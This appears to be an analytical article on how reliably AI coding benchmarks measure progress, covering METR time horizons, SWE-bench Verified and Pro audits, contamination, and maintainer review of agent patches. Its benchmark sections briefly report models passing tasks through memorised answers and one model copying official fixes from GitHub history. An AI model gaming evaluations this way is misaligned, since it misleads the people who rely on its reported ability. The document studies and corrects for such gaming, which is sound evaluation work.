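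Log-likelihood heavily penalizes confident mistakes. If the curve predicts a 50% chance of success and the model fails, the penalty is −ln(0.5), or 0.69. If the curve predicts 99.9%, the penalty for the same failure is −ln(0.001), or 6.9, ten times as much. Claude Opus 4.6 occasionally fails tasks that should be very easy for it. These failures make the fitted curve shallower, because a shallow curve predicts a lower chance of success on easy tasks and so reduces the penalty. A shallow curve raises a strong model's horizon.

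METR's published 50% and 80% horizons imply a β of about 0.59 for the real record and at least 0.92 for the improved one. These values give the following predictions:

| Human time for the task | Predicted success, real record | Predicted success, all short tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 98% | 99.7% |
| 15 minutes | 91% | 96% |
| 2 hours | 74% | 80% |
| 8 hours | 56% | 53% |
| 30 hours | 37% | 25% |

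For tasks of up to eight hours, the curves are never more than about seven percentage points apart. They differ most at 30 hours, where the suite has almost no tasks to test which is right.

For a model this close to the limit, a benchmark audit that repairs a broken five-minute task could lower the 50% horizon, even though the repair turns failures into passes. Counting a cheating run on a very short task as a failure could raise it. When METR counted all the short tasks as solved, the horizon dropped substantially only for Claude Opus 4.6, so this effect shouldn't distort the estimates for weaker models much.

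### Other reasonable choices

METR's Alexander Barry then tested how much other defensible choices would change the results. The table shows the figures for Claude Opus 4.6, or for recent models generally where the analysis gives only a range.

| Choice | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Standard fit after the correction | 11h59m | about 1h10m |
| All tasks under 15 minutes counted as solved | about 9 hours | over 2 hours |
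| Alternative curves, recent models | up to 35% lower | up to 100% higher |
| Private tasks only | 7h11m | about 51 minutes |
| Task lengths capped at eight hours, recent models | 10–15% lower | less affected |
| Adjusted for noisy human times | 7h38m | 1h16m |
| Adjusted for noise, private tasks only | 5h20m | 1h01m |

The alternative curves are mostly meant to reduce the influence of failures on easy tasks. One multiplies every predicted success rate by 0.995, so even the easiest task has a one-in-200 chance of failure. Another, the Weibull curve, comes from survival analysis and treats failing a task like dying partway through it. Others minimise squared errors instead of maximising likelihood, or take a simple average of the success rates on tasks of similar length.

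The cap tests whether exaggerated human times for the longest tasks explain the high horizons. METR chose eight hours because it was fairly confident that several tasks take a person at least that long. The cap was bound to lower horizons somewhat, but some models still had horizons above eight hours, so gross overestimates for a few very long tasks can't be the main explanation.

### Estimating the effect of noisy human times

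A cap can't correct the error when METR lists a two-hour task at six hours. Such errors are unknown and can't be removed directly, so METR estimated their effect with simulation and extrapolation (SIMEX). An analyst using this method adds more errors to the task times, measures how the result changes, and extrapolates back to estimate the result without errors.

The analysis has four steps:

1. Measure the existing noise. On tasks with several human attempts, 80% of individual times were within about a factor of 3 of the estimated true length. Where METR had both a researcher's estimate and measured times, 80% of estimates were within a factor of 4.
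2. Multiply the task times by further random factors of a chosen size, and do this 200 times for each size. Tasks with several human attempts get smaller factors because their average is more reliable.
3. Fit the success curve to each altered dataset and find how the horizon changes, on average, as the noise increases.
4. Extend that relationship back to the point where the added noise is minus the existing amount, which represents perfectly accurate task times.

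METR assumed that noise multiplies the horizon by e^(g·λ), where λ is the added noise as a multiple of the existing noise and g is a number fitted to the simulations. Doubling the noise means λ = 1, and removing it means λ = −1. For Claude Opus 4.6, the adjusted horizon of 7h38m is 0.64 times the original. Doubling the noise must therefore have raised the horizon, on average, by the inverse of that ratio, or a factor of about 1.57.

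Results varied widely around that average. In the simulations that added about as much noise as the data already had, the horizon rose by between 0% and 150%. METR therefore can't rule out any reduction between 0% and 60%, and it warns readers not to rely too heavily on the adjusted figures.

The adjustment made different curves agree much more closely, which is more informative than the adjusted horizon alone. The unadjusted figures below are calculated from METR's percentage changes.

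| Curve | Before noise adjustment | After noise adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic, separate β for each model | 12 hours | 7h38m |
| Logistic, success rates multiplied by 0.995 | about 11 hours | 7h04m |
| Weibull | about 11 hours | 6h49m |
| Logistic, one β for all models | about 8h20m | 7h51m |

When all models share a single β, one model's failures on easy tasks can't flatten its own curve much, and the estimate from this fit was already close to the adjusted ones. This fit also best predicted results on tasks left out of the fitting. These two findings make about eight hours a better central estimate than 12 for Claude Opus 4.6 on this suite, although the data are too noisy to exclude 12.

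### Whether to treat a shared direction as noise

Most of these choices lower recent models' 50% horizons, and many raise their 80% horizons. METR points out that the results generally stay within the published confidence intervals, and it considers task selection a larger source of uncertainty than the analysis. Both points are fair, but the choices still differ from random noise, which would push some estimates up and others down. If most reasonable alternatives lower an estimate, it is probably too high.

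An interval of 5 to 66 hours contains both 8 and 12 hours, but a forecaster who fits a trend line uses the central estimate. Widening the interval doesn't change that estimate, so the forecaster should also lower it.

Most of the alternative curves address the same problem, the influence of easy tasks on β, so the number that agree is weak evidence of how far to move the estimates. Some other choices raise the estimates. Removing seven faulty tasks increased GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's horizon by 28%. In a reply to *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, a statistician who works with METR describes his own Bayesian model, which uses only tasks with measured human times. Its 50% horizons were often somewhat higher than METR's, and its 80% horizons for recent leading models were about twice as high.

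A bias that affects only the strongest models also changes the slope of the trend. METR found that noise in task times had no substantial effect on 50% horizons for models before Claude Opus 4.5. If the noise-adjusted 7h38m is right for Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-4 stays at 4 minutes, the doubling time between them rises from 141 to 155 days. This is a larger change than the March correction made, though a fit that included the models in between would probably change less.

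### Fourteen tasks between one and four hours

In December 2025, the forum post *How to game the METR plot* argued that people were drawing large conclusions from very few tasks. The best models' horizons were between one and four hours for most of 2025, and TH1 had only 14 tasks in that range. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed about 60% of its runs on tasks of one to two hours but none on the six tasks of two to four hours. Its horizon was estimated at 59 minutes.

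The post also argues that developers could raise their models' horizons, even unintentionally, by training on similar work, since descriptions of the tasks are public and many tasks in this range are cybersecurity contests or machine-learning problems. It further suggests that the logistic curve may produce the exponential trend almost automatically. It recovers much the same trend from each model's overall success rate, using a fixed β of 0.7 and ignoring which tasks the model passed.

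METR staff replied in the comments. One, speaking personally, fitted a deliberately crude curve and still got exponential growth, though with huge error bars. The staff member attributed the trend to the tasks being spread roughly evenly across the logarithm of their length, and to models' raw scores having risen at a roughly steady rate. If each doubling of the horizon requires passing about the same number of extra tasks, a steady rise in passes doubles the horizon at a steady rate. Another commenter added that any model that solves an extra task gets a longer horizon, but it stays on the trend only if it is released at the right time.

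One of the time-horizon paper's authors disagreed with some of the post but put the limited number and range of tasks near the top of his own list of reasons for caution. He expanded that list into METR's January 2026 note on the method's limits, where he adds that it makes little sense to care whether a new model is 10% or 20% above the previous best.

A calculation with the invented six-length suite helps show how much the 14 tasks matter. If the suite has 104 tasks, as many as TH1 has beyond its very short ones, raising the horizon from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 56 minutes to Claude Opus 4.5's 289 minutes requires solving about 20 more tasks. Two-hour tasks account for only 30% of that gain, and shorter and longer tasks account for about 35% each. The trend through 2025 therefore depends on far more than the tasks between one and four hours, and one lucky result couldn't have produced it.

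A single model's estimated horizon is much more sensitive to small changes in its results. At a horizon of about three hours, solving one more task in every run raises the estimate by about 9%, and solving two more raises it by 18%. Tasks outside the one-to-four-hour range affect the estimate only through the fitted curve, so how much they help also depends on whether the curve has the right shape. Another commenter avoided this problem by estimating success rates only from tasks of similar length, and found a similar overall trend with wider intervals. The replies answer the claim that the logistic curve creates the exponential trend, but the growth rate over any single year remains poorly measured.

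### The 16-hour limit

On 8 May 2026, when METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its tracker, it also added a warning that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current task suite. METR doesn't explain on the tracker why it chose 16 hours, but the longest task in the suite is 30 hours, less than twice that length. With Claude Opus 4.6's β of 0.59, a model with a 16-hour horizon would still pass about 41% of 30-hour tasks, so the suite would contain no tasks that it reliably fails. A horizon above 30 hours is entirely an extrapolation, because no task is long enough for the model's fitted success rate to fall to 50%.

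A model with a measured horizon of 40 hours has passed many of the longest tasks, which is good evidence that it is near or beyond the limit of the suite. The measurement is a poor guide to how far beyond, and the model's true horizon on similar work might be 15 hours or 100.

Treating a 40-hour estimate as an ordinary point in a trend fit gives an unreliable number a large influence on the slope. Dropping every estimate above 16 hours makes recent progress look too slow, because among models whose true horizons are close to 16 hours, it removes those with lucky results and keeps those with unlucky ones. A better approach is to treat each estimate above 16 hours as a lower bound of 16 hours, as medical statisticians do with the survival times of patients who are still alive when a study ends. The trend line then has to pass near or above the bound, but the exact estimate no longer pulls it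 upwards.

The limit applies to TH1.1 and should be higher with the longer tasks that Kinniment and colleagues added in November 2026. But longer tasks are more expensive to time. If the human times for the new tasks are mostly estimates, as they are for the long tasks in TH1.1, errors in those times could remain a problem even for models well below the new limit.

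## SWE-bench audits and percentage scores with a false ceiling

A time horizon becomes unstable when a model passes nearly every task, but it can keep rising. A percentage score levels off below 100% if some of the tests are faulty, because a model can't pass those tests honestly. A forecaster who doesn't know this will conclude too early that progress is slowing.

One formula covers the main faults in SWE-bench and its successors. If an agent can solve a share p of the tasks correctly by honest work, its reported score is roughly

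S = C · p + e

C is the score ceiling, the highest score that honest, correct work can reach on a benchmark with faulty tasks. Tests that reject correct work lower it. The variable e is the share of tasks that the agent passes without solving them, and it rises when tests are weak or answers leak.

A low ceiling reduces strong agents' scores more than weak agents' scores. When the ceiling C is 0.84, an agent that can solve 20% of the tasks loses about 3 percentage points, and one that can solve 95% loses about 15. Broken tests therefore cause a slope error, as impossible tasks do in a time-horizon suite.

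### The February 2026 audit of SWE-bench Verified

The best score on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified rose only from 74.9% to 80.9% in the six months to February 2026. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) examines whether the remaining failures came from the models or from the tasks.

The audit covered the 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 didn't consistently solve in 64 runs. At least six experienced software engineers reviewed each problem independently, and another team rechecked every fault they reported. At least 59.4% of the 138 had serious faults in the tests or the problem description:

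- 35.5% had tests that demand a particular implementation. In one, the tests import a function called `get_annotation`, a name that the issue never mentions, so a working fix without that name fails.
- 18.8% had tests for features outside the description. In one, the developers' original change had fixed three separate issues, and the tests cover all three, but the agent is told about only one.
- 5.1% had other faults.

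OpenAI also found signs that the benchmark was in models' training data. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One of them requires a parameter called `edit_only`, which isn't explicitly specified in the issue. The model's written reasoning included the detail that Django had added this parameter around version 4.1.

To look for more cases, OpenAI had GPT-5 question three other models about each task for up to 15 turns. All three (GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview) reproduced the original fix or exact details of the problem for some tasks. OpenAI gives examples but no rate, so its evidence shows that the models had been exposed to the benchmark but not how many points this added to their scores. The 31 tasks make up 6.2% of the benchmark, about as much as the best score had risen in the previous six months. It is unclear whether that rise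 came from memory, because OpenAI doesn't say how many of the 31 tasks had already been solved by earlier models.

### A ceiling near 84%

The audit found faults in 82 of the 138 tasks it reviewed (59.4%), which leaves 418 of the benchmark's 500 tasks without a known fault. If an agent that doesn't cheat fails all 82 flawed tasks but can pass all the others, its maximum score is 418 / 500, or 83.6%.

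This is only a rough bound. A flawed test doesn't reject every correct solution, because an agent may happen to make the same choice as the developers or work it out from the surrounding code. In the other direction, OpenAI didn't audit the remaining 362 tasks, and some of their tests may also be too strict. If a share f of the tasks have flawed tests, and those tests accept a fraction g of correct solutions, the ceiling is

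C = 1 − f · (1 − g)

*Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (Aggarwal and Hu, 2026) gives rough values for both. Two language models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, read each task's description and tests and judged whether the tests would reject some reasonable correct fix. Both models flagged 117 of the 500 tasks. The top 30 public submissions solved an average of 31% of the flagged tasks and 88% of the others. The 31% is an imperfect estimate of g, because agents also fail for ordinary reasons and sometimes remember the answer.

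| Correct solutions that flawed tests accept (g) | Ceiling with 82 flawed tasks | Ceiling with 117 flawed tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 83.6% | 76.6% |
| 31% | 88.7% | 83.9% |
| 50% | 91.8% | 88.3% |

A sensible central estimate of the ceiling is 84%, but the high 80s are also plausible. The best score, 80.9%, is above the lowest ceiling in the table, so either some correct solutions pass the flawed tests or models have information about what the tests require.

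Scores above the ceiling have the same ambiguity. A model that scores 90% has passed 450 tasks, including at least 32 of the 82 flawed ones. It may have guessed the unstated details, inferred them from the code or remembered them. Aggarwal and Hu suggest asking models to reproduce those details from the issue, with and without access to the code, and comparing the results across release dates. Until someone does this, a forecaster can't tell how much of a score above 84% reflects skill.

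### A plateau without a slowdown

In an invented example, the odds of success on sound tasks quadruple every year across a series of models. No model passes a flawed task, which caps scores at 83.6%. Dividing the reported scores by 0.836 gives the true success rates on sound tasks.

| Year | Reported score | Rescaled score | Yearly gain, reported | Yearly gain, rescaled | Yearly growth in odds, reported | Yearly growth in odds, rescaled |
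|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 41.8% | 50.0% | | | | |
| 1 | 66.9% | 80.0% | 25.1 points | 30.0 points | 2.8× | 4× |
| 2 | 78.7% | 94.1% | 11.8 points | 14.1 points | 1.8× | 4× |
| 3 | 82.3% | 98.5% | 3.6 points | 4.3 points | 1.3× | 4× |

Rescaling raises every yearly gain by the same 20%, so the scores still plateau in percentage points. Any percentage has to flatten as it approaches its maximum, so forecasters often fit an S-shaped curve, which assumes that the odds of solving a task grow by a constant factor each year as the score approaches 100%. On the reported scores, yearly growth in the odds falls from 2.8-fold to 1.3-fold, and progress appears to be stalling well short of 100%. On the rescaled scores, growth in the odds does not slow.

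The real scores on SWE-bench Verified are harder to interpret because the result depends on the exact ceiling. The table rescales the score increase from 74.9% to 80.9%.

| Assumed ceiling | Rescaled start | Rescaled end | Gain at a yearly rate | Growth in odds over six months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 74.9% | 80.9% | 12.0 points | 1.4× |
| 88.7% | 84.4% | 91.2% | 13.5 points | 1.9× |
| 83.6% | 89.6% | 96.8% | 14.4 points | 3.5× |

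Lowering the assumed ceiling from 88.7% to 83.6% raises the six-month growth in odds from 1.9-fold to 3.5-fold. With the lower ceiling, only about 13 solvable tasks remained unsolved. Memorised answers would lower the growth estimate. If they accounted for half of the six-point rise, the real gain would be only three points. The plateau of early 2026 is therefore poor evidence that coding agents were improving more slowly, but it doesn't show that they kept up their earlier pace either.

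### SWE-bench Pro's rise from 23.3% to 80.3%

In February, OpenAI recommended that developers report scores on SWE-bench Pro instead. This newer benchmark has 731 public tasks, which generally require longer code changes. In July, OpenAI withdrew the recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. By then, leading models' scores on the public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months.

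OpenAI twice reviewed 286 tasks that an automated filter had flagged as suspicious. In one review, investigator agents examined the tasks and a researcher made the final decision, judging 200 broken (27.4% of the benchmark). In the other, five software engineers reviewed each task, and they judged 249 broken (34.1%). OpenAI summarises the results as about 30% of the benchmark being broken.

Overly strict tests and incomplete or misleading descriptions lower the ceiling because they make correct work fail. Tests that check too little don't lower it, since they let incomplete work pass. The agents put 4.1% of the benchmark in this last category, and the engineers put 9.4%. Excluding those tasks leaves about 170 to 180 whose tests could reject correct work, which puts the ceiling at 75% to 77%.

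The 80.3% score, or 587 tasks, is above that ceiling. It is about 26 to 36 tasks more than a model could pass without leaked answers if every flawed test rejected its solution. Good guesses could explain some of the extra passes, but leaked answers are also a likely source. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-bench Pro from its rankings because some models copied solutions from the projects' stored history.

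*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) measured how much copying can raise a benchmark score. One frontier model had copied the official fix from GitHub on 351 of the tasks it solved. With GitHub blocked, it still passed only 237 of them. The 114 lost passes equal 15.6 percentage points, close to the 14 points that Cursor found for Opus 4.8 Max. The paper also cites a separate repair project, SWE-Bench Pro Verified. After that project blocked leaks, 186 of one model's passes became failures and 15 failures became passes, a net loss of about 23 points if the comparison covered all 731 tasks.

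The audit and the leaks cast doubt mainly on the upper part of the rise. As a pessimistic case, suppose the early score of 23.3% needed no correction, while the later score included 23.4 points from leaks and 9.4 points from tests that check too little. The corrected later score would be 47.5%, still twice the early one, even with no credit for correct work that broken tests rejected. The models clearly improved a lot, but the 57-point rise in eight months is not a reliable measure of how fast.

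Dan and colleagues, most of whom work at Scale AI, the company behind SWE-bench Pro, then repaired the benchmark. They changed 391 tasks and discarded 89, leaving 642. More than half of the changed tasks needed only a fix to the grading set-up, such as correcting a script that ran unrelated tests. Others needed a clearer instruction. One task required an application's name to appear as "Sample", but its instruction led agents to report "Sample.app". No configuration tested on the old version had solved it, and all five systems solved it once the instruction mentioned the suffix.

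On the repaired tasks, with no internet access except to the model itself, Claude Opus 5 scored 99.4% and GPT-6 Astra 96.9%, so many of the failures that had kept strong agents below 100% came from flaws in the tasks. The 99.4% isn't a corrected version of the 80.3%, because the set of tasks is different, the instructions now state more of what the tests check, and models may still remember the published fixes. The repaired benchmark also leaves little room to measure further progress, since all 11 systems tested scored between 87.2% and 99.4%. None of those systems is old enough to show how the repairs would change the longer trend.

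### Checks from outside OpenAI

OpenAI ran both audits. The company competes on these benchmarks, so it has an interest in blaming the tasks when its scores stop rising. It also chose the 138 problems in the first audit because its model often failed them, so the 59.4% figure can't be applied to the whole benchmark.

Aggarwal and Hu, at Purdue University, checked every task. Their two judges flagged 23% of SWE-bench Verified and 35% of the public SWE-bench Pro tasks. OpenAI's 82 tasks make up 16% of SWE-bench Verified. On held-out tasks with known answers, the judges caught 89% of the overly strict tests and wrongly flagged 4% of the sound ones. Their agreement with OpenAI is not fully independent, because many of the known answers come from OpenAI's 2024 reviewers and one of the judges is an OpenAI model. No SWE-bench Pro tasks were known to be sound, so the false alarm rate on that benchmark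 is unknown.

The researchers then tested the flags by running code. Claude Opus 5.5 loosened the flagged tests on SWE-bench Verified so that they accepted other reasonable fixes. Each new test still had to fail on the unrepaired code and pass on the official fix. Of 2,186 solutions that the original tests had rejected, 61% passed the loosened ones. When the researchers forced the model to loosen tests that neither judge had flagged, 29% of rejected solutions passed, so some of the 61% are probably wrong solutions that passed only because the tests were weaker.

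Counting all of these passes would raise the score of each of the top 30 submissions by 33 to 60 tasks, or 6.6 to 12 percentage points. Aggarwal and Hu treat this increase as an upper bound. The result supports OpenAI's claim that strict tests lower scores by a meaningful amount, without relying on OpenAI's review of the 138 problems.

### Stronger tests for older and newer systems

Other researchers looked for tests with the opposite fault of accepting incorrect solutions. How stricter tests affect the trend depends on whether they lower the scores of older and newer systems by different amounts.

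*UTBoost* (2025) added generated tests and fixed the program that reads the test results. It found 169 wrongly accepted solutions on SWE-bench Verified among the 45 ranked systems, the best of which scored 55%. That is an average of just under four tasks, or 0.75 percentage points, per system. *SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) later applied UTBoost's tests to 30 systems that scored between 70% and 79%. Their scores fell by an average of 0.70 points, so by this measure the newer systems' scores were no more inflated than the older systems'.

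Yu and colleagues' own tests were much harder to pass. They used a language model to write plausible but wrong fixes that the existing tests accepted, and then to write new tests that caught them. The new tests rejected 19.8% of the solutions that had passed and lowered the 30 systems' scores by an average of 14.6 points. The study also covers older models running in the same simple scaffold:

| Model | Original score | Score with stronger tests | Points lost | Share of passes lost | Fall in odds |
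|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, November 2024 version | 23.2% | 16.8% | 6.4 | 28% | 33% |
| o3, April 2025 | 58.4% | 43.8% | 14.6 | 25% | 44% |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | 65.0% | 48.6% | 16.4 | 25% | 49% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | 74.4% | 58.0% | 16.4 | 22% | 52% |

Newer models lost more points in the correction because they had more passes, though each pass was, if anything, slightly more likely to remain valid. The gain from GPT-4o to Claude Opus 4.5, about a year apart, shrinks from 51.2 to 41.2 points. The gain in the log-odds of passing, which is closer to what a time horizon measures, shrinks by 15%. Weak tests therefore made progress look somewhat faster than it was.

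Yu and colleagues inspected the stronger tests by hand and had to correct those for 53 of the 500 tasks because they required details of the official fix. If similar faults remain, the new scores are too low. Better automated tests also can't determine whether a project's maintainers would accept the code, which requires human review.

The two kinds of correction partly offset each other. Aggarwal and Hu's loosened tests would raise the typical top submission's score by up to 9 points, while Yu and colleagues' stricter tests would lower it by about 15. A reported score in the mid-70s could therefore be close to an agent's real ability even though many individual grades are wrong.

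### The 70-day doubling time

In March 2025, Kwa and colleagues also calculated time horizons from SWE-bench Verified to check their main result. The horizons doubled about every 70 days, compared with 104 days for 2024 models on METR's own tasks. Taken at face value, this would mean agents were improving even faster than METR's trend showed.

The calculation used published results for six models. The benchmark's annotators had put each task into one of four ranges according to how long a fix would take, and Kwa and colleagues took the geometric mean of each range's ends. Tasks of 15 minutes to an hour became 30 minutes, tasks of one to four hours became 120 minutes, and tasks under 15 minutes became 3.9 minutes. Fitting the usual success curve gave these 50% time horizons:

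| Model | On SWE-bench Verified | On METR's tasks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, November 2023 version | 1.2 min | 8.6 min |
| Claude 3 Opus, March 2024 | 0.8 min | 6.4 min |
| GPT-4o, May 2024 | 6.0 min | 9.2 min |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, June 2024 | 5.9 min | 18.2 min |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, October 2024 | 16.9 min | 29.0 min |
| o1, December 2024 | 51.2 min | 39.2 min |

A least-squares line through the SWE-bench column gives the same 70 days, while one through the METR column gives about 155 days. The results for the same six models therefore differ by more than a factor of two. The paper's METR figure of 104 days leaves out the 2023 model.

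Most of the disagreement comes from the human times. METR had people attempt four tasks in the shortest range, which took them 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes. The geometric mean is 32.9 minutes, more than eight times the assumed 3.9. Two tasks in the one-to-four-hour range took 131.6 minutes on average, close to the assumed 120. Older, weaker models pass mainly short tasks, so understating the length of those tasks makes their horizons much too short and the trend line too steep.

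The annotators' estimates rise from 3.9 to 120 minutes, which is 4.9 doublings, while the measured times rise from 32.9 to 131.6 minutes, which is two. If the annotators' scale is stretched by the same proportion throughout, the real horizons doubled only 2 / 4.9 times as often, and the doubling time is about 173 days instead of 70. That is close to the 155 days on METR's own tasks, but it is based on only six timed tasks.

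The annotators may have been right, because they were estimating times for an engineer who had already spent a few hours getting to know the code, while METR's participants were new to it. An extra half hour of reading makes a four-minute fix take more than eight times as long, but a two-hour fix only 25% longer. The estimated rate of progress therefore depends on whose working time defines task length.

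OpenAI's audit affects the 70-day figure much less, because the best public system scored only 55% around the end of 2024, far below the ceiling. For a rise from 20% to 50%, rescaling scores so that 83.6% counts as 100% increases growth in log-odds by 12%, which would shorten 70 days to about 62. Yu and colleagues' stronger tests have the opposite effect, reducing that growth by 12% between GPT-4o and o3, which would lengthen 70 days to about 80. Memorised answers could also have made the trend too steep, but OpenAI tested for them only in later models.

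The audits matter much more to anyone extending the SWE-bench trend into 2026, including forecasters who use a SWE-bench score as their milestone. Only three tasks on SWE-bench Verified are estimated to take more than four hours, and Aggarwal and Hu's judges flagged 85% of the tasks that none of the top 30 submissions solved. That leaves few hard but sound tasks for estimating a strong model's time horizon.

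## Agent work that passes tests but fails human review

Tests like those in SWE-bench check whether a fix works. Before a software project's maintainers merge a patch into its code, they also expect tests for the new behaviour, documentation, and code that is readable and follows the project's usual style. A stricter way to score an agent is to ask whether a reviewer would accept its work as submitted.

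An agent's work can fail human review even if the agent didn't cheat. For example, an agent can fix a bug without writing the documentation. Strict scoring counts that run as a success because the agent broke no rule, so an evaluator could remove every cheating run and still overstate how much usable work the agent produces.

### Eighteen tasks from two projects

METR's *Research Update* (2025) compared test results with human review of agent work on 18 issues from two large open-source projects, stdlib-js and hypothesis. The issues came from an earlier METR trial in which AI tools unexpectedly slowed experienced developers down. Maintainers took 20 minutes to four hours to resolve each issue, with an average of 1.3 hours.

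An agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted the issues without seeing the tests that human developers had written for their own fixes. METR scored the agent's work algorithmically by running those tests. For holistic scoring, METR's researchers read the patch and judged whether the project could merge it without substantial extra work. They excluded runs in which the agent had found the human fix online.

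The agent passed the tests in 38% of runs, give or take 19 percentage points. METR reviewed one patch for each of 15 tasks. Four of the 15 patches had passed the tests, and none was ready to merge.

| Defect | 11 patches that failed the tests | 4 patches that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Main function missing or wrong | 100% | 25% |
| Too few tests | 91% | 100% |
| Poor or missing documentation | 89% | 75% |
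| Formatting or typing errors | 73% | 75% |
| Other problems with code quality | 64% | 50% |

Apart from problems with the main functionality, passing patches had about as many kinds of defect as failing ones. But METR estimated that a person would need only 26 minutes on average to finish each of the four passing patches, about a third of the time the original work took. These estimates are rough, and the projects' maintainers didn't make them.

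Four patches are too few to measure an acceptance rate. If maintainers would accept half of all passing patches, a sample of four would contain no acceptable ones about 6% of the time. In the forum discussion of *METR Research Update*, a commenter asked for a repeat with another model because Claude 3.7 Sonnet was notorious for ignoring what users wanted.

### Four maintainers and 296 patches

METR's *Many SWE-bench Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) tested five models by having project maintainers review 296 patches written by agents. The study covered 95 of the 500 issues in SWE-bench Verified, from the Python projects scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest. Two maintainers from scikit-learn and one each from Sphinx and pytest reviewed the patches without being told whether a person or an AI had written them.

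The maintainers either accepted each patch or requested changes. METR asked them to overlook missing tests, because nobody had told the agents to include them. This favoured the agents, since having too few tests had been the most common defect among passing patches in 2025.

Maintainers also reject work by people. To measure how often, METR gave them 47 of the original human patches, all of which the projects had already merged. The maintainers accepted only 68%. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, so a model with 34% of its patches accepted gets a corrected score of 50%. Without this correction, an agent that did as well as the human developers would seem to fail on about a third of the issues.

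On average, test scores were 24.2 percentage points higher than corrected acceptance, with a standard error of 2.7 points. Without the correction, the gap was 34.9 points. The two gaps imply that the agents passed the tests on about 58% of issues and produced an acceptable patch on about 23%, or 33% after the correction. Maintainers therefore accepted about 39% of the agents' passing patches, compared with 68% of the human ones.

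METR calculated its standard errors as if the 68% were exact. With a sample of 47 patches, the 95% interval for that figure is roughly 55% to 81%, which would put the corrected gap between 16 and 30 points. METR also assumed that maintainers would reject every patch that failed the tests. In a check of 27 issues, it found one valid fix that the tests had rejected, although OpenAI's audit suggests that overly strict tests are more common than that. If maintainers would have accepted some of the failing patches, the gap is smaller than METR's estimate.

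### Whether acceptance improved more slowly

A gap of 24 points affects estimates of the rate of progress only if the gap differs between older and newer models. METR fitted straight lines to both sets of scores and found that test scores rose 9.6 points a year faster than corrected acceptance, with a standard error of 5.5. The evidence that the rates differ is weak and depends on which data the comparison includes. The intervals below are the estimates plus or minus 1.96 standard errors.

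| Data | Average gap, in points | Extra yearly rise in test scores, in points | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five models, corrected | 24.2 | 9.6 | −1 to 20 |
| All five models, uncorrected | 34.9 | 15.5 | 6 to 25 |
| Without GPT-5, corrected | 20.6 | 4.1 | −20 to 28 |
| scikit-learn only, corrected | 18.3 | −12.1 | −32 to 8 |
| Sphinx only, corrected | 23.3 | 21.4 | 7 to 36 |
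| pytest only, corrected | 43.1 | 23.7 | 3 to 44 |

Every row shows a large gap in level, but the difference in slope ranges from clearly positive to negative. That difference shrinks by more than half when METR leaves out GPT-5, which wasn't the best model on the benchmark when it came out.

The gap between test scores and maintainer acceptance can widen in percentage points even if maintainers accept the same share of passing patches from every model. The corrected and uncorrected results imply that test scores rose by about 28 points a year and corrected acceptance by about 18, so the gap widened by about 10 points a year. With a constant acceptance share, it would have widened by about 12, so there is no sign that newer models' passing patches were less acceptable than older models'. Measured in odds, acceptance still grew roughly a quarter more slowly than test scores.

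Entropic Thoughts' blog post *Are LLMs not getting better?* uses the same data to draw the much stronger conclusion that language models' programming ability had not improved for over a year. It left out each model in turn and predicted that model's acceptance rate from the other four. A constant rate gave the smallest squared error (0.0100), compared with 0.0117 for a single step up in late 2024 and 0.0129 for a rising line.

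Five models are too few to support that conclusion. Four of them came out within about seven months of each other, so predicting the fifth, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, means extending a line eight months back from a short, noisy stretch of data. A rising line predicts poorly in such a test even when models are really improving. Accept-or-reject decisions also hide some progress. According to METR's breakdown of the rejections, Claude Opus 4 had barely more patches accepted than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but it failed only on code quality for many issues where Claude 3.7 Sonnet had failed the tests.

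The blog post acknowledges that nobody had measured merge rates as carefully for models after Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025. Later models may have improved substantially. METR's *February 2026 Progress Report* (2026) found signs that recent models do speed up experienced developers, but the signs come from a trial whose design METR no longer considers reliable.

### The gap in doublings

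METR also converted both sets of results into 50% time horizons, using the SWE-bench annotators' estimates of how long each fix would take.

| Model | Horizon by tests | Horizon by maintainers' decisions | Ratio | Ratio in doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, June 2024 | 4 min | 2 min | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | 31 min | 6 min | 5.2 | 2.4 |
| Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | 35 min | 4 min | 8.8 | 3.1 |
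| GPT-5, August 2025 | 39 min | 2 min | 19.5 | 4.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 | 50 min | 8 min | 6.3 | 2.6 |

If the ratio for Claude Sonnet 4.5 applied to every model, the difference would be a level error of 2.6 doublings. A least-squares line through the five test-based horizons has a doubling time of about 130 days, so by the delay formula every milestone would come about 344 days later.

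The line through the maintainer-based horizons is much flatter, with a doubling time of about 418 days. If that difference is real, test-based scores overstate how fast the horizons are growing as well as how long they are. The next table shows how long it would take to reach an eight-hour horizon, starting from Claude Sonnet 4.5's release date and horizon.

| Standard and assumed trend | Doubling time | Time to an eight-hour horizon |
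|---|---|---|
| Tests | 130 days | 1.2 years |
| Maintainers, constant gap | 130 days | 2.1 years |
| Maintainers, line without GPT-5 | 253 days | 4.1 years |
| Maintainers, line through all five models | 418 days | 6.8 years |

The last two rows differ by almost three years because of one model. METR's 95% interval allows the maintainer-based doubling time to be anything from two months shorter to 158 months longer than the test-based one, a range METR finds hard to take seriously. The study is therefore evidence of a large delay, but it can't show whether that delay is fixed or growing.

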